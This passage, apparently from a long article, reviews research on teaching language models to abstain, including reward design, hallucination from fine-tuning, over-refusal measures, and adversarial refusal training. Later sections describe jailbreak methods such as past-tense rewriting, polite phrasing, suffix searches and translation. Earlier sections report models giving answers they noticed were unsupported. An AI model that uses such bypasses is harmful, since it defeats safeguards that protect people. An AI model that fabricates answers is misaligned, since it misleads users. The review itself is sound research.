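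Reward models also guess when they score unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Their predictions for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1 if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards 0 if all were incorrect. Drifting towards 1 is worse, because a reward model that overrates claims it cannot check will train the main model to invent more of them, while one that underrates them will train it to leave them out.

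Kang and colleagues trained what they called a conservative reward model on sample answers written by Llama 2 7B. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, added 2 points for each true fact in an answer and subtracted 3 for each false one. The reward model also started from Llama 2 7B, so the sample answers were mostly wrong on topics unfamiliar to it, and it learned to predict low scores there. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that Llama 2 could not verify.

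| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The model trained with conservative rewards stated about as many true facts as the one trained with standard rewards, and far fewer false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog named Sam, while the conservatively trained model mentioned only short films featuring puppets.

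The two reward models differed in more than caution, though. The conservative one was trained on text by Llama 2, the same model whose text it scored during reinforcement learning, while the standard one was trained on text by a different model. Some of the conservative model's advantage may come from this closer match.

### Unfamiliar questions are not necessarily odd

In the MMLU and TriviaQA experiments, the copies of the model differed only in the labels or rewards used to train them, so these must have caused the different fallback replies. This is strong evidence that developers can choose how a model replies when it hasn't learned the answer.

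Kang and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about odd inputs. They drew their test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions to isolate gaps in the model's knowledge from differences in form. The test questions were therefore realistic, answerable and similar in style to the training questions. Kang and colleagues did not test whether a model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure films would say the same in response to nonsense questions about bonks and quoits.

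An odd question can also contain only familiar things. GPT-3's training data surely included a great deal about James I, the United States and the year 1620. If unfamiliarity triggers the fallback, a false premise that combines well-known names may not trigger it.

### How new facts damage old ones

Besides teaching a model to guess blindly on questions it could not answer before, fine-tuning can make it fail on questions it used to get right. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, reported that a model's tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as it learns examples containing new facts.

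One behavioural explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this against two alternatives, that the model runs out of room for facts and that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

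In the next experiment, the model learned the countries of invented places. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes. Replacing one piece of a realistic name with code reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8. With a million places, the loss was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. Both kinds of name involved the same number of facts and trained the model to answer equally often, so neither limited capacity nor a habit of answering explains the difference.

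Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of memory. After one training step on a new fact, the score of a possible answer y to an old question changes by

δ_y = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, k_new and k_old are the model's internal representations of the new and old subjects, u_y and u_a are the output directions for y and for the new fact's answer a, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two places similarly. A random code has less in common with Milan, so it does less harm.

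This is consistent with the blind-guess hypothesis, which is about questions whose answers the model never knew. But it means that fine-tuning can cause hallucination in two separate ways, and that better labels for unfamiliar questions may not repair the damage to the model's answers to familiar ones.

Penalising the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, a real instruction dataset, the two methods reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 and 0.9.

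The harm also depends on how the new facts are distributed. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented people. When every training fact of one type, such as university majors, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. The model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Similar wording spread the damage more than similar meaning did, with a loss of 16.6 points on a task with similar wording but a different meaning and 6.7 on one with the same meaning in different words. Ending the training with known facts, equal to 20% of the data, repaired most of the damage.

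Labelling odd questions "I don't know" adds no new facts, so it should avoid most of this harm. But if the side effects of abstention training also depend on wording, a model might start refusing sensible questions worded like the nonsense ones, as GPT-3 did with Sabeti's "How" questions.

### Removing what the model does not know

Developers can also remove facts the model does not know from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers to 3,468 real prompts into separate claims. For each claim, they asked the pretrained model five questions, twice each, and kept the claim if the model recalled it consistently. Another model rewrote each answer without the other claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

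In the most informative experiment, they varied the share of known claims in the answers but kept the same number of refusals, 302. They then asked Qwen3 4B for biographies of 500 people. It refused 214 times after training on known claims only, 13 times when half the claims were known, and 4 times when none were. The blind-guess hypothesis can explain this, since answers full of unknown claims teach a model to make things up and so compete with the refusals. (The answers also differed somewhat in length, which might have contributed.)

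Becker and colleagues also tested their main model on odd questions, which makes their study more relevant to transfer than Kang and colleagues' study. Half of the test questions were answerable, so the model's refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Kind of odd question | Refused odd questions, ordinary training | Refused odd questions, rewritten answers | Refused answerable questions, ordinary training | Refused answerable questions, rewritten answers |
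|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Made-up nouns put into normal questions | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Abstention carried over from ordinary prompts to odd ones, but much of the change was a general increase in refusals. The model became slightly better at separating answerable questions from those with invented words, and slightly worse at separating them from those with false premises. This would be expected if the model reacts to unfamiliar words, because a question with a false premise need not contain any. Some refusals of answerable questions may have been justified, since the model may not have known the answers. But it also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

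### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

R-Tuning, a widely used method, tests a model on its training questions and relabels the ones it gets wrong as "I don't know". This resembles the labelling that worked for Kang and colleagues, but a lucky guess can make an unknown fact look known. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, then fine-tuned the model only on the 25% of questions the classifier was most certain about. On a 0-to-100 score that combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones, Llama 3 8B reached 77.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.4 under R-Tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not in the training data, it reached 64.0, compared with 58.7. The gains are modest, and questions that a model half knows remain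 a problem.

Reinforcement learning can update the estimate as the model changes. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a two-way reward, which only distinguished right answers from all other replies, with a three-way reward, which also gave 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination. Training with the two-way reward reduced abstention almost to zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

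A fixed three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions at 0, the average is −0.75, so the algorithm reinforces abstaining, even if the model would have found the right answer with more attempts. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that such groups dominate early training and can lead a model to abstain on every question. Learning then stops because all replies earn the same reward.

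The method penalises abstention if any reply in the group is correct, and rewards it if none is. In the first stage of training, it rewards only correct answers on half the questions, so that the model first learns to use what it knows. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on Natural Questions. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test that was not part of the training.

| Training | Natural Questions: right / abstained / wrong | ARC-Challenge: right / abstained / wrong |
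|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Two-way reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

After R-Tuning, the model made almost no errors on the science test because it refused almost every question, including most of those it could have answered. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) reports the same problem with other data. Training Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, cut its accuracy on TriviaQA from 68.4% to 26.3%. The paper's method, which rewards a model for expressing confidence only when its sampled answers agree, kept accuracy at 61.7%.

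KARL's result on the science test is better evidence of useful transfer. For every 100 questions, the model made about 7 fewer errors and lost about 2 right answers. But on Natural Questions, the model gave 56.3% right answers with the two-way reward and 42.7% with KARL, so the more cautious KARL model missed some answers it could have learned to give. These questions were not odd ones either. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AbstentionBench to test another reward that adapts to the model's sampled replies. It beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

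### Abstaining without being ignorant

Models sometimes abstain even when they have an answer, while all these methods assume that a model should abstain when it lacks one. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose the option "Unknown", then asked the same questions without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Under Kang and colleagues' rewards, with 0 points for abstaining, answering at that success rate would earn 5 × 0.66 − 3 = 0.3 points on average, so the models should have answered.

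When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, rather than that they could not answer it. A model's statement that a question has no answer is therefore weak evidence that it has found something wrong with the question. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single unanswerable question, without a labelled answer, was enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

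## Experiments that train on impossible and incomplete questions

Unanswerable questions are easier to label for training than unfamiliar ones, because "I don't know" is the right reply for every model. The right label for an unfamiliar question depends on what the model being trained knows. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used unanswerable questions to repair a side effect of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, often to mathematics problems.

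Every problem in the usual training set has an answer, so refusing never earns a reward. After training on these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, refused only 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. Shi and colleagues found this drop in refusals in all four models they trained, and call it the "hallucination tax".

### Five ways to make a problem unanswerable

They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote solvable problems in one of five ways:

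- *Deleting key information.* In one problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, other lists fit equally well.
- *Making key information ambiguous.* A problem about the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} becomes one about "the set of some positive integers".
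- *Adding unrealistic conditions.* Shi and colleagues define these as conditions that conflict with real-world logic, but their example is purely mathematical. A polynomial has to equal 1 at the points 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 3n − 1, a number that can never be in that sequence.
- *Asking about an unrelated object.* A problem mentions the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15 and then asks for "the previous angle".
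- *Deleting the question.* Only the set-up remains.

The researchers let o3-mini choose how to make each problem unanswerable, or leave it unchanged, because they wanted to avoid obvious faults such as a clock showing 25:15. The problems in the resulting dataset, SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), therefore look normal, unlike "How many bonks are in a quoit?", and a model may have to work through one to find the fault. Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's changes had worked. Some of the other 13% were probably still solvable, in which case training rewarded the model for refusing a sound problem.

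### The reward rule and its results

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. They also told the model, in every problem, to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The rewards were as follows:

| Problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 1 |

For solvable problems, this rule still grades only accuracy, which rewards guessing. But a model cannot always tell which problems are solvable. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that the model would solve it with probability q if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − u)q on average, and "I don't know" earns u. If u is 10% and q is 5%, answering earns 0.045 and abstaining earns 0.1. The rule thus favours abstaining on hard problems, even ones that are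 very probably solvable, which might reduce ordinary errors as a side effect.

The table compares ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning with the version that included 10% SUM problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: refused | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Unanswerable SUM problems: refused | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
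| Unanswerable factual questions: refused | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K (school word problems): right | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems): right | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| AMC23 (a competition): right | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The two larger models learned to refuse broken problems, including word problems that people had written. On the blackboard problem without its starting point, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with SUM answered that the first number and the length of the list were both unknown.

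The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematics problems but still lost 10 points on AMC23, so extra refusals probably don't explain that loss. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the 7-point loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be partly noise. With 30% SUM problems, the smallest model's average refusal rate across the three unanswerable tests jumped to about 90%. But larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on solvable ones. At 50%, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

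### Did caution about mathematics carry over to facts?

The best evidence of transfer seems to be the jump from 9% to 99% on factual questions from SelfAware, a set that includes questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to reason about their own uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge.

But all 1,032 factual questions they used were unanswerable. Their other refusal tests used mathematics problems, and their five answerable benchmarks covered mathematics and some science but no general knowledge. A model that replied "I don't know" to every general-knowledge question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without lowering its scores on the other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have become better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it may also have started refusing answerable ones, such as what the capital of California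 is.

Some of the gain may also be a change of wording, because the scoring counted a refusal only if the model gave "I don't know" as its final answer. An explanation that nobody has ever found an alien therefore counted as a failure.

The study also doesn't show whether the training reduced errors on ordinary problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of very hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 25% right after ordinary training and 23% after training with SUM. It would be a substantial benefit if many of the remaining wrong answers had become "I don't know", but Shi and colleagues reported only accuracy on these problems, which is the same whether a model answers wrongly or abstains.

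In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on SUM with a stricter reward. The model lost 1 point for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem. It gained 0.3 for saying it to an unanswerable one, and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. For a problem that the model would solve 5% of the time, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds about 51%, even if the model is certain to identify the fault. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, the threshold is about 5%. Liang and colleagues also measured how often the model refused answerable questions on their own test, but on SelfAware they again reported only refusals of unanswerable ones.

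### Training on one payphone question

*AbstentionOPSD* is a better test of transfer because it includes answerable questions in every subject it tests outside mathematics. Its single training question asks what a 36-minute payphone call would cost, and gives the price per minute after the 16th minute but not the price of the first 16 minutes.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" is frozen and gets an instruction to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and abstain if it isn't. The "student" gets only the question. It writes 32 replies, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those the teacher assigns after the same text. The loss is

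L = E_y [ (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) × ln( π(v | x, y_<t) / π₀(v | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

- x is the question, and c is the teacher's instruction.
- y is a reply of T tokens written by the student, and y_<t is the part of it before token t.
- v runs over all possible next tokens.
- π gives the student's probabilities, and π₀ gives the teacher's.

As a simplified example, suppose that only two next tokens are possible at some point in the reply, one that begins an invented price and one that begins an abstention. If the student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% and the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, that point adds 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln(1/4), or about 0.83, to the sum. Points where the two copies agree add nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the instruction would have changed the reply, and nobody has to supply an answer or label the question as unanswerable.

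After ten updates, the researchers tested the student without the instruction on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. These came from seven benchmarks, four of them in the same style as the training problem and the others in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, were:

| Version of the model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
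|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Qwen3-8B improved by about as much. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, training on the payphone question worked less well than simply giving the instruction.

These gains do show transfer across subjects. One physics question asked for "its oscillation frequency" without saying what "it" was. The original model assumed a magnetic system and chose an answer, while the trained model abstained. But this question, like the payphone question, was missing information, so the results are weaker evidence of transfer to questions with false premises or invented words.

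In a control experiment, the researchers put the missing price back into the payphone question and trained on that version, and abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 45.8%. Five short questions with no mathematics, such as what decision an unspecified policy requires, raised it to 76.7% on average. Missing information therefore seems to matter more than the subject, but it may not be the whole explanation, since training on an unrelated, solvable problem about apples raised abstention to 60.9%.

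### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could check whether the original Qwen3-4B had missed the faults in the questions or found them and answered anyway. Its reasoning explicitly identified the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable cases, but in 135 of those 316 (42.7%) it still gave an unsupported answer. One question asked for the cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. The model noted in its reasoning that the number and length of the sessions were missing, then assumed one hour a week because the problem was "likely expecting a numerical answer", and answered $750.

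After training, the model identified the fault in 356 cases and overrode its own finding in 16 of them (4.5%). At least three quarters of the improvement therefore came from acting on faults it found, and the rest from finding more of them. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before training (AUROC 0.957) and after (0.955).

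As with Cammarata's prompt for GPT-3, the model already had most of the ability to tell the questions apart. The method may therefore not help with subtle factual hallucinations, as the paper acknowledges, because neither copy of the model detects any uncertainty in them. A birthday that the model has learned wrongly could easily be such a case.

### Abstention training meets a video game

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Its questions are about Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items and creatures. For each question, the models received five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and they could also use their own knowledge. The 700 answerable questions were about content in that version of the wiki. The other 300 were about later additions, so a model that had neither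 seen nor been given the facts should have admitted that it didn't know.

Two of the models were trained with Trust-Align, which teaches models to answer only from supplied documents and to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. The table compares them with the models they started from. The two approximate figures are calculated from the accuracies beside them.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | Accuracy when attempted |
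|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

After training, accuracy on the questions the models attempted rose by about 2 points for the smaller model and fell by 3 for the larger one. Both should have become much more accurate on these questions if the training had taught them to recognise which ones they could answer. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused, the original model had scored 43.2%, not far below its overall 49.1%, so many of the refusals replaced good answers.

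The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which trained its models to ignore their own knowledge, because the test allowed them to use it. But this can explain only a small part of the refusals, because for 91% of the answerable questions, one of the five supplied passages contained the answer.

Minecraft's updates also reveal a risk in training models to reject invented things. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The item is real but was added after the cut-off, so a model with older information cannot distinguish it from an invented one. Qwen3 32B answered that it was not a recognised item and would therefore provide no protection, but it gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues call this "premise denial" and do not count it as abstention, because the model had no grounds to say the item did not exist. A test built only from invented items would have rewarded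 the same answer.

### Better judgement or more reluctance?

A model abstains on more unanswerable questions if it becomes more reluctant, requiring stronger grounds before it answers any question, or if its judgement improves and it gets better at telling which questions to answer. Refusal rates like those on SelfAware do not show which change occurred.

Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether people can hear a faint tone, since some listeners report a tone more readily than others. Signal detection theory separates a listener's sensitivity from this readiness. Applied to abstention, its measure of sensitivity is

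d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and F is the share of answerable questions on which it does. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. More reluctance raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged, provided that the signs of trouble the model detects are normally distributed, with equal spread, for both kinds of question. The published results give these values:

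| Model | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 0.0% | about 2.9 |
| The same, trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 |
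| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 |

(The first value treats the original Qwen3-4B's zero refusals as half a refusal, because z(0) is infinite. The first two rows come from a different test than the others, so only changes within a test are meaningful.)

By this measure, the payphone question made Qwen3-4B more likely to refuse questions but no better at telling answerable ones from unanswerable ones, which is consistent with the classifier's nearly constant AUROC. Some increase in refusals was still warranted, because the original model refused none of the answerable questions and answered more than half of the unanswerable ones.

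The training added about 39 correct abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions and lost 3.5 right answers per 100 answerable ones. If the two count equally, the training is worthwhile only when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. The threshold would be lower where an invented answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

The Trust-Align models became more reluctant to answer and worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at least on Minecraft. Abstain-R1 did better, abstaining on 12 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than its original model did with the same prompt, but on only about 3 points more of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning moved all three models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and attempting, rather than beyond it. They compared the models with the best result among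 40 configurations of other models, most of them much larger, so a small model could improve on its original version and still fall short. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% and attempted more of the answerable questions.

For ordinary questions, a useful check is to compare the errors avoided with the right answers lost. If a model refused at random, wrong and right answers would fall in the same proportion. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with instructions that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME, a difficult competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told always to attempt an answer, and 8.9% when told to be careful and avoid guessing. Errors fell by 89%, but right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model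 was clearly refusing selectively.

Like Gao and colleagues, they had found that a fixed reward for abstaining could make a model abstain on everything and stop learning. They therefore maximised

(1 − c) × ln(P_right) + c × ln(1 − P_wrong)

where P_right and P_wrong are the model's probabilities of answering rightly and wrongly, and c sets the degree of caution. As P_right approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to solve some problems remains.

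Although this training used solvable problems, the model also became more cautious about unanswerable questions in other subjects. Its average F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 to 0.677 under instructions to be increasingly cautious, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of similar size. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of abstentions that were correct and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always abstained would score 0.667 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, so the higher F1 is much weaker evidence of judgement than the AIME result.

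Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate checker to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, the system with the checker answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong, while a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence answered 20.2% and got 23.0% wrong. Because the checker released more answers than the filter, its lower error rate cannot be explained by greater reluctance to answer. Training the answering model itself with reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. The checker also transferred poorly. On Natural Questions, under a scoring rule that penalised errors, it beat the simpler filter but scored below a system that never answered.

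## Experiments with adversarial training and altered prompts

Adversarial training starts with an ordinary input rather than a question with missing information. It searches for the change that hurts the model most and trains the model to respond well anyway. The goal is for the model to give the right response despite the change, not to notice that no answer exists. In most recent work on chat models, the right response is to refuse a harmful request, so most of these studies measure refusals or accuracy on standard tests rather than hallucination. They still provide evidence on how far training on one kind of altered input carries over to other kinds and to ordinary tasks.

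### The min-max objective

The standard objective is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is an input and y is its correct output. E is the average over the training distribution D.
- δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those smaller than some limit ε.
- f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered input.
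- L is the loss for that output when the correct one is y.

The inner "max" searches for the allowed change with the highest loss, and the outer "min" adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. Suppose three changes to an input give losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Training on random changes would lower their average, about 0.93, while adversarial training would use only the change with a loss of 2.3. After the update, a different change may have the highest loss, so the search has to start again.

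The search usually takes several small steps. At each one, it computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ and moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

δ ← Π(δ + α × g/‖g‖)

α is the step size, and Π shrinks δ back to the limit when δ exceeds it. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computation.

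This works well for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A word cannot become slightly different, so researchers have to choose between two kinds of change:

- *Discrete changes* replace or add real tokens. The search can't simply follow the gradient, and ten extra tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10^45 combinations. A replacement can also change the right answer, as "Ninety" does in place of "California".
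- *Continuous changes* add small numbers to the embeddings. The gradient method works again, but the altered embeddings usually match no real word. Whether training on them protects a model against real text is therefore already a question of transfer.

### From FreeLB to chat models

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) used continuous changes to improve accuracy rather than security. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, language models from before the chatbot era, on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The passes that compute the gradient for the change δ also yield the gradient for the model's parameters θ with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages the θ gradients over all the steps of the search, then updates the model once.

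Adversarial training raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks with ordinary inputs, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. These small gains directly support the claim that training on disturbed inputs can reduce errors on undisturbed ones. In contrast, adversarial training had usually made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. But GLUE mostly tests whether a model understands the text it is given. Learning to treat similar inputs alike could help with that, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

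For chat models, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used a harmful prompt x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner search looks for the change δ that makes ŷ most likely. The outer update then minimises

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third preserves good replies y_u to ordinary prompts x_u. Earlier researchers had found that a model may learn to refuse everything without such a term.

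R2D2, an older method, used discrete changes and needed 2,570 passes through the network for each training example. Training with continuous changes to the embeddings needed 20 passes per example and about 299 times less computation overall. The protection also worked against attacks in real text. An automated search for harmful suffixes succeeded on 70% of requests to the original Gemma, a small open model, and on 5% after training. In a variant of the method, the same fine-tuning without changes to the embeddings did not improve robustness, so the altered inputs were necessary.

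The model trained with R2D2 also learned to react to phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, much as both of Sabeti's examples beginning with "How" had been nonsense. It answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, compared with 97.5% for a model trained with continuous changes. Testers had missed this problem because they usually ran standard tests without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in a real conversation.

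### Past-tense and translated requests

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* provides the best evidence on transfer between kinds of input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any reply was harmful. The success rate against the R2D2 model rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for past-tense ones with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 21% to 56% with Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge.

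Models with ordinary refusal training failed too. Past-tense rewriting raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. A single rewriting succeeded in 57% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. Past-tense requests may succeed because they look like harmless questions about history. This fits the results for GPT-4o, where future-tense rewriting had a lower success rate of 61%. It fits R2D2 less well, because future-tense rewriting succeeded 94% of the time, almost as often as past-tense rewriting. R2D2's tendency to refuse commands may explain much of its failure, because the past-tense rewriting also turned commands into questions.

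Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
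| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Refusals carried over from 50 harmful requests to 50 different ones in the same tense, although refusals of direct requests had not carried over to the past tense. Some of this improvement came from the model refusing more often in general, as the last column shows, but the 2% mixture cut harmful replies by two thirds and raised over-refusal by only 3 points. If abstention training works similarly, nonsense questions on many topics but in one format would be a poor training set, and a test in the same format would not reveal the problem.

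Evidence on translation is mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that bypassed refusal training by translating prompts into languages with little available text. Both can be true if transfer depends on how similarly a model represents the training language and the prompt's language.

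### Training on random tokens

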